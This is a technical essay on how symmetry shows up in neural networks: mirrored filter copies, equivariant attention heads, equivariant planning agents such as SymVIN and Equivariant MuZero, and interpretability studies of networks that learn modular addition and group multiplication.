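With tanh in the first layer, the 64 first-layer filters were mostly of the types the theorem predicts: symmetric filters, filters with a mirrored copy, and filters with a mirrored and negated copy. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that also satisfies σ(t) − σ(−t) = t, many filters had a copy that was negated but not mirrored. This was most common in the autoencoder, which benefits from passing the image through unchanged, as the four-neuron network above does.

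Bökman and Kahl (2023), in *Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries*, give a reason to expect mirrored copies in ordinary ReLU networks anyway. As in the argument about ensembles, a network trained on mirror-symmetric data has an equally likely partner with all its filters mirrored. A separate conjecture is that, for most pairs of trained networks, reordering the channels of one would bring the two close enough to average their weights without losing accuracy. If so, reordering should also bring a network close to its own mirrored partner, so it should contain approximate mirrored copies of its filters.

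To test whether symmetric behaviour forces symmetric weights, researchers mirrored every filter in a trained network, reordered the channels to match the original, and averaged the two sets of weights. They then measured how much accuracy the network lost from this averaging. A network with exactly mirror-symmetric layers should lose no accuracy. They compared this drop in accuracy with the invariance error, the relative change in the network's output when the image is mirrored.

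| Network | Invariance error | Accuracy lost by averaging |
|---|---|---|
| VGG11 on CIFAR10, no mirrored training images | 0.410 | 5.0% |
| VGG11, with mirrored training images | 0.282 | 4.0% |
| VGG11, with a penalty for asymmetric outputs | 0.063 | 0.2% |
| VGG11, mirror symmetry imposed | about 0 | 0.1% |
| ResNet50 on ImageNet, older supervised recipe | 0.228 | 3.8% |
| ResNet50, same recipe with the penalty | 0.070 | 0.5% |
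| ResNet50, trained without labels (MoCo v3) | 0.160 | 8.1% |
| ResNet50, trained without labels (DINO) | 0.169 | 16.6% |

The penalised networks support the idea that networks with almost exactly symmetric behaviour also have nearly symmetric layers, even with ReLU. When the symmetry error is moderate, however, behaviour is a poor guide to how symmetric the layers are. The networks trained without labels had more symmetric outputs than the ordinary supervised ResNet50 but lost far more accuracy. Part of that loss may be because Bökman and Kahl's method for matching channels sometimes fails.

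They also describe a way for a network to be invariant on its data without copies. If a feature appears in several orientations in every image, the network needs to detect only one of them. For example, every closed rectangular room has four corners, one in each orientation. An agent could recognise closed rooms by looking only for north-west corners, and rotating the room would never reveal this.

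### Attention heads

Transformers, the networks behind most language models, move information between tokens with attention layers. Each layer has several heads working in parallel. In head h, token i attends to token j in proportion to exp(xᵢᵀMₕxⱼ), where Mₕ is the head's QK matrix. The OV matrix Rₕ determines what the head passes on from the tokens it attends to.

Shahverdi and colleagues trained an autoencoder with an eight-head attention layer. When they mirrored the image, most heads' attention patterns were approximately mirrored too, but two heads also traded places, like the neurons in the tanh example.

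Ông and Bökman worked out every way in which a single attention layer can be equivariant, assuming at least three tokens and a group that acts on every token's features by rotations or reflections. Suppose that all heads have different QK matrices and that none has a zero OV matrix. Then the layer is equivariant exactly when, for every head h and transformation g, there is a head h′ with

Mₕ′ = g Mₕ g⁻¹ and Rₕ′ = g Rₕ g⁻¹

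where g acts in the same way on inputs and outputs. So with two heads and a mirror symmetry, either each head is its own mirror image or the two are mirror images of each other. Attention has none of the unexpected solutions that ReLU networks have. If several heads share a QK matrix, though, the condition applies only to the sum of their OV matrices, so the individual heads may look lopsided.

Ông and Bökman saw this in a layer with 32 heads, trained to add numbers modulo 15 with a penalty for breaking the symmetry. Twenty-six heads formed 15 clusters, with the heads in each cluster sharing a QK matrix, and the clusters formed one orbit. The OV matrices formed an orbit only when summed within each cluster. Two other heads were each symmetric on their own. The remaining four formed a square, which cannot be an orbit because 4 does not divide 15. These four accounted for only about 0.5% of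 the heads' total squared weight, so the layer could be almost equivariant despite them.

The same experiment shows that symmetric weights and good performance don't always occur together. When trained on the task alone, the layer learned to add without becoming equivariant. With the penalty, the modulo-15 layer became almost equivariant but scored 0% on test problems, despite a perfect training score. A modulo-24 layer also had orbits and scored 100%.

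Imposing equivariance on an attention layer reduces what it can compute, even when the symmetry is correct. With a fixed number and size of heads, the equivariant layers fall into many separate families, which differ in how the symmetry permutes the heads and how each head divides its dimensions among different kinds of symmetric feature. An architecture with built-in symmetry can cover at most one of these families. For D4 acting on 768-dimensional tokens, with eight heads of 96 dimensions each, Ông and Bökman prove that there are at least about 1.6 × 10⁹⁶ families.

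They also trained six small D4-equivariant layers from different families to imitate one another. With two exceptions, each could learn only from a teacher in its own family, while an unconstrained layer could learn from all six. A researcher who imposes symmetry to make a network easier to interpret may therefore exclude the solution that ordinary training would have found. Using eight times as many heads, one set for each member of D4, can keep every option available. The number of free parameters stays the same, but the layer needs at least eight times as much computation.

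All this concerns a single layer. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) shows that one layer is identifiable once we merge the heads that share a QK matrix. *Identifiability and Observability of Deep Normalized Attention* (Konda, 2026) proves that a stack of single-head softmax attention layers is identifiable for almost all weights, once we combine matrices that affect the function only through their product. The stack has no skip connections and lacks the feedforward layers that transformers place between attention layers. Whether deep multi-head attention is identifiable remains an open question.

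Konda also shows that a parameter can be fully determined in principle but almost impossible to recover. In one example, only one weight in the network's last layer is unknown, and it has to be estimated from a noisy output. When the noise rose from about 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 1.6 × 10⁻⁷, the relative error in the estimate rose from 0.5% to 131%. Likewise, a network whose behaviour is very slightly asymmetric could have weights that are far from symmetric.

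### What a test on an agent can show

An ordinary game-playing agent violates several of the theorem's conditions. It usually has ReLU-like activations or skip connections, and its symmetry is approximate. If it is recurrent, like the Sokoban player that Bush and colleagues probed, it uses the same weights at every step, whereas the theorem applies to networks in which each layer has its own weights.

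The theorem also requires equivariance on the whole input space, but a board game supplies only certain inputs, such as 1 for a wall and 0 for an open square. An agent could behave symmetrically on every possible board and still break the symmetry at values in between. Ông and Bökman use this to explain why the layer that learned to add did not become equivariant, since its inputs were also zeros and ones.

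If we record only the move an agent makes, we miss changes in the probabilities of the other moves. Comparing the full set of action probabilities before and after rotation is a stricter test.

Clearly failing a symmetry test proves more than passing it. If an agent's action probabilities don't rotate with the maze, at least one layer breaks the symmetry, because equivariant layers always combine into an equivariant network. The failure doesn't show which layer, and the others may still contain many exact copies. Passing the test makes copies more likely, especially if the symmetry is nearly exact on many varied mazes, but the researcher still has to find them.

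The proof suggests a way to check a proposed set of copies. A researcher first matches the hidden units across rotated mazes, allowing for changes of sign or scale. Applying the quarter-turn matches twice should then give the half-turn matches, and applying them four times should return every unit to itself. Ông and Bökman ran this kind of check on the six heads of an unconstrained final layer in an otherwise D4-equivariant vision transformer, trained without a symmetry penalty. The matches combined exactly as the members of D4 do. Four heads formed one orbit, and the other two were each symmetric on their own.

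## How is symmetry built into a planning network, and what does that save?

If a symmetry is built into a network, researchers don't have to search for copied units, because the designer decides before training which units are copies of which. Designers usually build in the symmetry by weight tying, which makes several weights share one value.

### From weight tying to group convolution

An ordinary convolutional layer already uses the same weights at every position. Suppose a layer takes 32 channels on a square board and outputs 32 new ones, and each new value depends on the 3 × 3 neighbourhood of its square. Each pair of input and output channels needs a 3 × 3 filter, so the layer has 32 × 32 × 9 = 9,216 weights, whatever the board size. If each square had its own weights, a 10 × 10 board would need 921,600 of them and a 50 × 50 board about 23 million.

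Group convolution extends the tying to rotations. We arrange the 32 channels into 8 families of 4, with one member of each family for each compass direction. A quarter turn of the board should now rotate the picture in each channel and also move it to the next member of the family. Write W[a, b] for the filter from input channel a to output channel b, and ∗ for convolution. Output channel b is

y_b = Σ_a W[a, b] ∗ x_a

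After we rotate the input by g, the picture from channel a is in channel g·a, so output channel g·b becomes

Σ_a W[g·a, g·b] ∗ (g·x_a)

Equivariance requires this to equal g·y_b. Rotating the result of a convolution is the same as rotating both the filter and the picture, so

g·y_b = Σ_a (g·W[a, b]) ∗ (g·x_a)

The two expressions agree for every input exactly when

W[g·a, g·b] = g·W[a, b]

For example, the filter from a "west" channel to a "north" channel must be the filter from "north" to "east" in the same two families, rotated by a quarter turn. The 1,024 filters therefore fall into 256 sets of four, with 256 × 9 = 2,304 free weights. With D4 there are 4 families of 8 channels, so the filters fall into 128 sets of eight, with 1,152 free weights.

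The saving from rotation doesn't grow with the size of the board, unlike the saving from sharing across positions. On the 50 × 50 board, sharing across positions divides the number of weights by 2,500, and sharing across the four rotations in C4 divides it by a further 4.

Experimenters often use this saving to add channels, so the networks they compare have equal numbers of weights. In the example, a C4 layer with 16 families of 4 channels has 16 × 16 × 4 × 9 = 9,216 weights, the same as the ordinary layer. Either network then has 1,024 distinct filters to study. The equivariant network has 16 families of channels to explain, compared with 32 separate channels in the ordinary one, which is half as many rather than a quarter.

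### Policies that turn with the state

Van der Pol and colleagues applied weight tying to reinforcement-learning agents. Their MDP homomorphic networks satisfy

π(g·s) = K_g π(s)

where π(s) is the list of action probabilities in state s, and K_g is the matrix that reorders the list. For a quarter turn of the maze, K_g moves the probability of "east" to "north", and so on. A stack of equivariant layers is equivariant as a whole, so it is enough for each layer's weight matrix W to satisfy K_g W = W L_g, where L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g its output.

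Designers used to solve these equations by hand for each group. Van der Pol and colleagues solve them numerically with an average they call the symmetrizer:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g

where |G| is the number of transformations in the group. The average turns any matrix into one that satisfies the constraint, and leaves a matrix unchanged if it satisfies the constraint already.

Pole balancing gives a small example. The state consists of four numbers (the position and velocity of the cart, and the angle and angular velocity of the pole), and a mirror reflection flips all their signs and swaps the actions "left" and "right". Suppose one layer, without constant terms, computes a score for each action from a row of four weights, u for "left" and v for "right". The symmetrizer replaces these rows with (u − v)/2 and (v − u)/2. The two scores are then negatives of each other, which leaves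 four free weights instead of eight. For larger layers, the method symmetrizes many random matrices, extracts a set of basis matrices from the results, and trains only the coefficients that combine them.

Van der Pol and colleagues tested the networks on pole balancing, Pong, and a 7 × 7 grid with wrap-around edges where the agent chases randomly moving prey. In all three tasks, the equivariant networks learned faster than ordinary networks with a similar number of weights. They also learned faster than networks that combined random or deliberately asymmetric basis matrices, so the advantage did not come just from training coefficients instead of weights. In Pong they also beat two forms of data augmentation, but those runs covered only the first 15 million frames, and training on Pong typically takes 50 to 200 million. The advantage was much smaller in the video game Breakout.

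One variant kept only the early layers equivariant and put an ordinary network on top. It still learned faster than a fully ordinary network. A researcher who examined such an agent would find exact copies in the early layers but might not find any in the layers that choose the action.

### Value iteration as a convolution

The networks in the previous experiments map a state to an action, and nothing in their design makes them plan. Zhao and colleagues started from value iteration, a classical planning algorithm, and built its symmetry into a network.

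Value iteration computes the value V(s) of every state, which is the best discounted reward available from there. It starts with V₀ = 0 everywhere and repeats two steps:

Q_{k+1}(s, a) = R_M(s, a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(s′ | s, a) V_k(s′)

V_{k+1}(s) = max_a Q_{k+1}(s, a)

Here M is the map, R_M the reward on that map, P the transition probability and γ the discount factor. In the three-by-three maze from the introduction, with γ = 0.9 and a reward of 1 for reaching the exit, the north square gets value 1 in the first round. The centre gets 0.9 in the second, the south square 0.81 in the third, and the agent's corner 0.729 in the fourth. If the agent always moves to the best neighbour, its route is east, north, north, west.

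To see that an update commutes with rotation, replace M by g·M and V_k by its rotated copy, which has the value V_k(s′) at the square g·s′. The new Q at the square g·s for the move g·a is

R_{g·M}(g·s, g·a) + γ Σ_{s′} P(g·s′ | g·s, g·a) V_k(s′)

The reward term equals R_M(s, a) because the map, the square and the move all rotated together. The transition probabilities are equal for the same reason, so the whole expression equals the old Q_{k+1}(s, a). The maximum over moves doesn't depend on their order, so the new value map is the old one rotated. The starting map of zeros is symmetric, so by induction the two computations match at every step.

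The sum over s′ is also a convolution, provided that each move shifts the agent in the same way at every square. Walls violate this condition, because "north" does nothing when the agent is directly below a wall. An earlier design, the value iteration network (VIN), lets the agent enter wall squares but makes the reward for doing so low enough to deter it. "North" then always moves the agent one square up, and a 3 × 3 filter with a single 1 can look up the value of that square. The four moves need four such filters, which are rotated copies of one another.

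A VIN learns its filters from examples, and ordinary training need not make them rotated or reflected copies of one another. Zhao and colleagues built two planners that enforce this symmetry. SymVIN ties the filters under D4, the group of rotations and reflections of a square, using steerable convolution, which generalises group convolution by letting channels transform in ways other than permutation. SymGPPN adds the same tying to a gated path-planning network (GPPN), which replaces the value update with a recurrent unit. Because the original GPPN is not fully convolutional, Zhao and colleagues also tested a convolutional version, ConvGPPN, which makes it possible to separate the effect of sharing weights across positions from the effect of sharing them across rotations and reflections.

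All five planners trained on 10,000 random maps. The table gives the percentage of 2,000 unseen maps each planner solved, averaged over three training runs. In the visual task, the planner had to work out the map from panoramic images, and in the last task, it planned the motion of a two-jointed arm from a picture of the obstacles.

| Planner | 15 × 15 maze | 50 × 50 maze | Visual maze | Robot arm |
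|---|---|---|---|---|
| VIN | 66.97 | 57.92 | 50.83 | 80.44 |
| SymVIN | 98.99 | 86.20 | 95.50 | 91.10 |
| GPPN | 96.36 | 91.84 | 93.13 | 3.67 |
| ConvGPPN | 99.75 | 97.21 | 98.55 | 89.88 |
| SymGPPN | 99.98 | 99.49 | 99.78 | 90.50 |

On the 50 × 50 mazes, replacing GPPN with ConvGPPN cut the failure rate from 8.2% to 2.8%, and adding rotations and reflections (the group D4) cut it to 0.5%. The gain from D4 was far larger for VIN, which was a much weaker planner without it. Some of the gain may come from the equivariant layers having more channels than the ordinary ones. On the robot arm, difficulty reading the obstacles from the picture limited all the planners, and symmetry helped ConvGPPN very little.

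Textbook value iteration stores one invariant number per square. Zhao and colleagues found that SymVIN worked better when its "value" consisted of sets of eight channels that D4 permutes. They suggest that allowing only invariant channels between updates creates an unnecessary bottleneck. So even a network modelled on value iteration may not compute values in the textbook sense. The architecture guarantees how the eight channels are related, but a researcher reverse-engineering the network would still have to find out what any one of them represents.

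### Searching with a symmetric model

*Equivariant MuZero* (Deac, Weber and Papamakarios, 2023) imposed C4 symmetry on an agent that plans by explicit search. MuZero, a DeepMind program, learns a model of its environment and uses it to simulate sequences of moves. Its search favours moves that led to high predicted returns, moves to which its policy network gives high probability, and moves it has rarely tried.

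The equivariant version passes four rotated copies of the board through the same encoder, producing four internal states. Rotating the board only reorders these states. In the simpler of two designs, one network predicts the next internal state for each copy separately, and the agent adds up the four sets of predicted rewards, values and action probabilities.

Deac and colleagues proved that the search is symmetric, which does not follow automatically from using symmetric networks. Their proof compares a search from a state with a search from the rotated state. The two searches' records match at the start because neither has tried any moves. If the records match up to rotation after some number of simulations, the next simulated move in one search is the rotated counterpart of the next move in the other, as long as the search breaks ties at random. The model then predicts matching rewards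 and values, so the records still match after the update.

In the experiments, the agents trained on five 14 × 14 mazes from a simplified Pac-Man. Equivariant MuZero earned as much reward on rotated versions of these mazes as on the originals, and it also did well on new mazes. Standard MuZero did much worse on both the rotated and the new mazes. Replacing the equivariant policy network with an ordinary one made little difference, but replacing the encoder removed the whole advantage. With 100 or more training mazes, the differences between the agents shrank. In Chaser, a similar game with 64 × 64 mazes, the equivariant agents still beat the others after training on 500 mazes.

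A researcher studying the simpler design could treat it as four identical planners whose predictions are added together, so explaining one would explain all four. But the symmetry doesn't constrain the networks inside each copy, which are ordinary networks with 128 hidden channels. They could contain unrelated mechanisms for walls to the north and walls to the east, since the agent as a whole is equivariant whatever they compute. Group convolution also ties the internal filters, so a researcher can use the symmetry to study the mechanisms inside the network too.

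Deac and colleagues mention another planner, EDGI, which produces a whole trajectory at once by gradually removing noise from a random one. Its network is equivariant to rotations and shifts in three-dimensional space, to shifts in time, and to reordering of objects. Users can softly break the symmetry for a particular task by guiding the denoising. In navigation and object manipulation, EDGI learned from much less data than non-equivariant models and generalised better to transformed tasks.

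### Choosing coordinates instead of tying weights

A designer can also remove a symmetry before the problem reaches the network. Sevincel (2026), in *What Symmetry Buys a Learned Motion Planner*, compared this approach with the alternatives on a small spherical robot flying between 40 obstacles. The start and the goal define a coordinate system, with its origin halfway between them and its first axis pointing from start to goal. In these coordinates, the six numbers that describe the two points reduce to one, the distance between them. Moving or rotating the whole problem leaves the network's input unchanged except for a possible rotation about the line from start to goal. No continuous rule can remove that rotation, because it would have to choose a perpendicular direction for every direction in space, which the hairy ball theorem shows can't be done continuously.

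The learned planners trained on 60 environments, and Sevincel tested them on 500 problems in 50 new ones.

| Planner | Collision-free paths |
|---|---|
| Straight line from start to goal | 15.6% |
| Learned, ordinary coordinates | 14.6% |
| Learned, start–goal coordinates | 51.1% |
| Learned, start–goal coordinates, plus distance and direction to the nearest obstacle | 79.4% |
| RRT-Connect, a classical planner | 99.6% |

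Sevincel then tried to handle the remaining rotation through data augmentation, averaging the network's output over rotations, and an equivariant architecture. None of these raised the success rate by more than 0.8 percentage points, although the equivariant architecture reached any given success rate two to three times sooner. Averaging changed the trained network's output by only about 1.7%, because the network had already become nearly equivariant in training, though 48.9% of its paths still hit something. The near-equivariance fits the earlier finding that trained classifiers often learn much of a symmetry without having it built in.

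A good choice of coordinates can make behaviour equivariant without creating copies inside the network. For example, a program could rotate each maze until the exit is in the north-west quarter, give it to an ordinary network, and rotate the route back. If the exit is never on a boundary between quarters, the whole program is exactly equivariant under C4. The network still has to handle moves in all four directions, because routes wind around walls, but its mechanisms for those directions need not resemble one another. A researcher would have fewer situations to consider, but could not assume that an explanation of the feature for one direction also covers the other three.

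Wang (2026), in *Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group*, argues for building symmetry into the weights of world models, which predict the next state from the current state and action. If the model is equivariant, the world has the symmetry, and the group acts on the model's internal states by rotations or reflections, then rotating a situation rotates both the predicted and the correct next state. Since rotation preserves distances, the error is the same in every orientation. This holds for any weights, and therefore before, during and after training.

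Wang trained models on a limited range of orientations, then divided their error in the worst unseen range by their error in the training range. The ratio was 1.00 for the equivariant models. For larger unconstrained networks, the median was 12.7 in a two-dimensional task and 17.2 in a three-dimensional one. When those networks also trained on randomly rotated data, their ratios fell to between 1.06 and 1.46. Augmentation therefore removes most of the equivariant models' advantage if the designer knows the symmetry group and has the resources for it.

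An equivariant model's error is the same in every orientation, but it can still be large. In the three-dimensional task, the model's squared error was about 43% of the squared error from predicting no change, and the unconstrained networks did at least as well in the orientations seen in training. Wang also shows that an agent's behaviour inherits the model's symmetry only if its planner has that symmetry too. For example, a planner that limits each coordinate of an action separately favours some directions over others.

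### When the task breaks the symmetry

A network with a built-in symmetry applies it even where the task lacks it. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) studies this in a grid world where the agent observes only its own position and the goal's. The obstacles are unobserved and stay fixed, so rotating the agent and the goal can turn a free move into a collision. A strictly equivariant network must treat the two cases alike, so at best it fits an average over the rotations. If an obstacle blocks one of the four rotated versions of a move, all four moves fail a quarter of the time in the averaged task.

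An error in one state's value can spread to other states, because the value of a state depends on the values of the states that follow it. Let δ be the largest error that the false symmetry can cause in a single value update. Chang and colleagues prove that the resulting error in the optimal values is at most δ/(1 − γ). With a discount factor γ of 0.97, the bound is about 33δ. This is only an upper limit, but in the experiments, strictly equivariant agents did deteriorate much faster than ordinary ones as the number of obstacles grew.

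Chang and colleagues' remedy compares two networks' predictions of what happens next, one equivariant and one unconstrained. Where the predictions differ strongly, a gate switches the agent from its equivariant value and policy networks to unconstrained ones. With no obstacles, the agent behaved like a fully equivariant one, and it kept performing well as obstacles were added. On a simulated robot arm that had to reach a given position and orientation, strictly equivariant agents became unstable or failed, while the gated agent stayed stable. In a swimming task with nearly exact symmetry, strict equivariance gave the best final results. When a symmetry is broken almost everywhere, as some are by gravity, the gated agent relies mostly on its unconstrained networks and gains little over ordinary reinforcement learning.

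A trained gate could help a researcher by marking the situations where an explanation should not carry over from one orientation to another, but the researcher then has two sets of networks to explain. A simpler solution in the grid world is to include the obstacles in the state, as SymVIN and Equivariant MuZero do.

Camera angle causes a different problem. Rotating the objects on a table has the same effect as rotating the picture when the camera is directly overhead, but not when it views the table from the side. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry*, Wang, Park and colleagues (2022) distinguish two kinds of mismatch. Equivariance is incorrect when the transformed input can occur in the task but needs a different answer from the one the constraint forces the network to give. It is extrinsic when the transformed input never occurs, so the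 constraint doesn't force any errors on real inputs. Rotating a photograph taken from the side is an extrinsic case, because the camera never takes such a picture.

In one experiment, networks were given two pictures of three toy ducks and had to identify which of eight rotations related them. With tilted views and other corruptions that made the equivariance constraint extrinsic, equivariant networks beat ordinary ones, especially when data were scarce. To create incorrect equivariance, the experimenters reversed the direction of the correct rotation whenever the yellow duck was to the left of the orange one. The reversal doesn't change rotations by 0 and 180 degrees. For the other six, rotating the scene changes the correct answer half the time, so an invariant network can get at most half of them right. This limits its accuracy to 2/8 + (6/8)/2 = 62.5%, which matched the measured result.

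Simulated robots showed the same pattern. A D4-equivariant agent outperformed ordinary agents on five manipulation tasks seen through a tilted camera, though its performance dropped when the camera was close to table height. When the experimenters randomly reflected the camera image at every step but not the scene, the equivariant agent barely learned, because it had to reflect its action whenever the image was reflected. An ordinary convolutional agent still learned a useful policy.

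Extrinsic equivariance could mislead a researcher about what a feature means. The tied weights are rotated copies, but the copies respond to rotated pictures, and the task contains only rotated objects. For example, a filter that detects the near edge of a block in a tilted view has a copy that would detect the same edge if the whole picture were turned on its side. Since the task never contains such a picture, training may have given the copy some other use. An explanation of the first filter's weights therefore carries over exactly to the copy, but an explanation of what the filter means may not.

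### Has anyone taken an equivariant planner apart?

The experiments on equivariant planners measured learning speed, success rate, reward and prediction error, but not whether a person could understand the resulting network more easily. Nobody seems to have published a reverse-engineered equivariant planner, or a comparison of its circuits with those of a matching unconstrained planner. The nearest precedent is the equivariant image classifier that Olah and colleagues trained to check their curve-detector families, but its accuracy was too low for a fair comparison.

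In a planner built from group convolutions, weight tying guarantees that the copies exist and that their weights match exactly, and the channel numbering shows where they are. Experiments are still needed to determine whether a single member of a family is easier to understand than a channel in an ordinary planner. It could be harder if the constraint forces the network to combine several functions in one family.

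ConvGPPN and SymGPPN would make a good pair for such a test. Both are recurrent convolutional planners, and they solve 99.75% and 99.98% of the 15 × 15 test mazes, so any difference between their circuits would be unlikely to come from a difference in performance. VIN and SymVIN are closer to a known algorithm, but VIN fails on a third of those mazes, and it might be harder to explain than SymVIN only because it plans badly.

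Researchers would also have to decide what to hold equal in the comparison. If both networks have the same number of channels, the D4 planner has an eighth as many distinct filters and would probably look simpler by any count of parts, but that advantage disappears if they have the same number of weights. A fairer measure would be how much work it takes to explain each network well enough to pass the same causal tests, such as predicting how the route changes when a researcher alters one channel. The ordinary planner should also train on rotated and reflected maps, since this may give it many of the same filter copies without making it less flexible.

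## When the symmetry is known exactly, can the algorithm be read off?

Equivariant planners would be a hard test of whether symmetry makes networks easier to understand, because we can learn little about how to plan from a symmetry group. Researchers have already run a much easier test on small networks that learn the multiplication table of a finite group. The network receives two members of the group, a and b, and must output their product ab. In C4, for example, the product of a quarter turn and a half turn is a three-quarter turn.

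In this task, multiplying a on the left by any group element g multiplies the answer on the left by g, and multiplying b on the right by any h multiplies the answer on the right by h. These changes can turn any pair of inputs into any other, so a network that respects both symmetries and gets one product right must get them all right. The researcher also knows the group exactly and can check every input. If knowing a symmetry is ever enough to work out a network's algorithm, it should be enough here.

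### Adding numbers with waves

The simplest task of this kind is addition modulo p, in which numbers wrap around to 0 after p − 1. Modulo 7, for instance, 3 + 6 = 2. The group is the cyclic group, which consists of the p rotations of a regular p-sided polygon.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible sums modulo 113. It soon memorised those sums, but it took about 10,000 passes through the data before it could do the rest. Researchers call this delayed generalisation grokking. Nanda and colleagues then worked out how the finished network adds. Writing w for 2πk/p, where the whole number k is a frequency, the steps are:

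1. Turn a into the two waves cos(wa) and sin(wa), and do the same for b. Each pair of waves is a point on a circle, and adding 1 to a moves its point k/p of the way round.
2. Combine the waves, using cos(w(a+b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) and the matching identity for the sine. This adds the two angles.
3. Score each candidate answer c by cos(w(a+b−c)), and add up the scores over several frequencies.

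The cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when a + b − c is a multiple of p, which makes c the right answer. These are the scores for 3 + 6 modulo 7:

| Candidate answer c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |
| k = 2 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 1 | −0.22 | −0.90 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| k = 3 | 0.62 | −0.90 | 1 | −0.90 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.22 |
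| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 3 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

A single frequency is enough to give the right answer the highest score, but two wrong answers score fairly close to it. Each frequency has a different pair of close wrong answers, so adding the scores across frequencies widens the gap. Frequencies 4, 5 and 6 give the same scores as 3, 2 and 1.

There are 56 distinct frequencies modulo 113, and the main network used five. Scores of the form in step 3, at those five frequencies, explained 95% of the variance in the network's scores. Removing the five frequencies reduced the network's performance to chance, while removing all the others slightly improved it. This is strong causal evidence, and it came from analyzing the weights in terms of the group's own waves.

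The wrong choice of waves can hide a network's structure. Networks that multiply modulo a prime had seemed to use every frequency at once, with no clear structure. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) showed that earlier researchers had been using the waves of the wrong group. The nonzero numbers modulo a prime form a cyclic group under multiplication, but the cycle doesn't follow numerical order. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. To multiply 2 by 6, we can add their positions in this list (counting from 0), which are 2 and 3, and read off the number in position 5. That number is 5, which matches 12 modulo 7.

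Nguyen trained a transformer to multiply modulo 113 and reordered the numbers in this way. Four frequencies then stood out, and 496 of the 512 neurons in the middle layer each responded mainly to one frequency, whereas none did in the ordinary order. The evidence comes from these patterns rather than ablations, and the mechanism appeared in only about 80% of training runs, but the contrast shows how much a researcher can miss without the right group.

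### Two ways to add on the same circle

Even in modular addition, the waves do not settle the algorithm. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, compared two transformers that add modulo 59. One had ordinary attention, and the other had attention fixed at a constant. Both placed the numbers on circles. The ordinary one added angles as described above, which Zhong and colleagues call the clock algorithm. The other used what they call the pizza algorithm, which takes the midpoint of the two numbers' points and works out which slice of the circle it lies in. The scores are

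clock: cos(w(a+b−c))

pizza: |cos(w(a−b)/2)| · cos(w(a+b−c))

The extra factor is the midpoint's distance from the centre. If a and b are on opposite sides of the circle, the midpoint is close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. For 3 and 6 modulo 7, the factor is only 0.22 at frequency 1 but 0.90 at frequency 2, so a second circle can make up for the first. When Zhong and colleagues kept one circle of the constant-attention network, the pizza formula explained about 99% of the variance in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. The network's accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, compared with 100% for the ordinary transformer with three.

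The two algorithms also differ in symmetry. If we add 1 to both a and c, the clock score stays the same, but the pizza score usually changes because a − b has changed. Both algorithms can still give the right answer every time, so, as with an agent's moves, the difference shows up only in the full set of scores.

Whether a network learns the clock or the pizza algorithm seems to depend mainly on its architecture, since the clock has to multiply its inputs and attention makes that easy. The training method may matter less. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) trained networks to add modulo 31 with several learning rules and scored them on Zhong and colleagues' 0-to-1 measure, where low values indicate the pizza algorithm. Every run of every rule scored between 0.976 and 0.990, well within the clock range.

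*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are versions of one algorithm. At frequency 2 modulo 7, a wave that peaks at 0 is positive at 3, 0 and 4. These numbers are neighbours if we count in steps of 4: 0, 4, 1, 5, 2, 6, 3 and back to 0. A neuron that responds to this wave narrows the answer down to a few neighbours in this ordering, and neurons with other frequencies narrow it down to neighbours in other orderings. The answer is the number that appears in all of these groups. McCracken and colleagues proved that a number of frequencies proportional to log p, where p is the modulus, is enough to distinguish the answer clearly from the other numbers. They found roughly this growth in clocks, pizzas and other networks.

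This description covers more networks because it leaves out how they combine a and b. To predict which sums will fail when one circle is removed, we still have to know whether the network is a clock or a pizza.

### What replaces a wave in other groups

Unlike in a cyclic group, the order of multiplication matters in most groups. The standard example in this research is S5, the group of all 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Ordinary waves cannot describe S5 because they are built from single angles, which add up to the same total in any order.

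A representation assigns a square matrix R(g) to each member g of the group so that matrix multiplication matches group multiplication, R(gh) = R(g)R(h). A representation is irreducible if no smaller nonzero subspace is preserved by all of its matrices. Every representation of a finite group breaks down into irreducible ones. For the cyclic group, the irreducible representation with frequency k rotates the plane by 2πk/p for each step, and the entries of its matrices are the cosine and sine waves from modular addition.

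S5 has seven irreducible representations. The trivial one sends every rearrangement to 1. The sign representation sends a rearrangement to 1 if it takes an even number of swaps and to −1 if it takes an odd number. The standard representation comes from letting the rearrangements shuffle five coordinates and then removing the direction in which all five are equal, which leaves four dimensions. The remaining representations have dimensions 4, 5, 5 and 6.

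The character χ(g) is the sum of the diagonal entries of the matrix that represents g. It is largest when g is the identity, so χ(abc⁻¹) is largest when c = ab. For the cyclic group, this character is 2cos(w(a+b−c)), which is twice the clock score. For the standard representation of S5, it is the number of objects that abc⁻¹ leaves in place, minus one, so the right answer scores 4 and wrong answers score at most 2.

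### Matrices or cosets?

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that networks multiply in any finite group by looking up R(a) and R(b), multiplying them to get R(ab), and scoring each c by the character χ(abc⁻¹). They examined a network with one hidden layer of 128 neurons, trained on S5. The characters of two representations, sign and standard, explained 84.8% of the variance in its scores. Seven neurons were used for the sign representation, 119 were used for the standard one, and 2 never fired.

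Only about 11% of the variance in the standard neurons' activations came from R(ab). Deleting that part raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, which is worse than guessing. Deleting the parts that came from R(a) and R(b) alone did not hurt performance. Chughtai and colleagues found similar results for seven groups.

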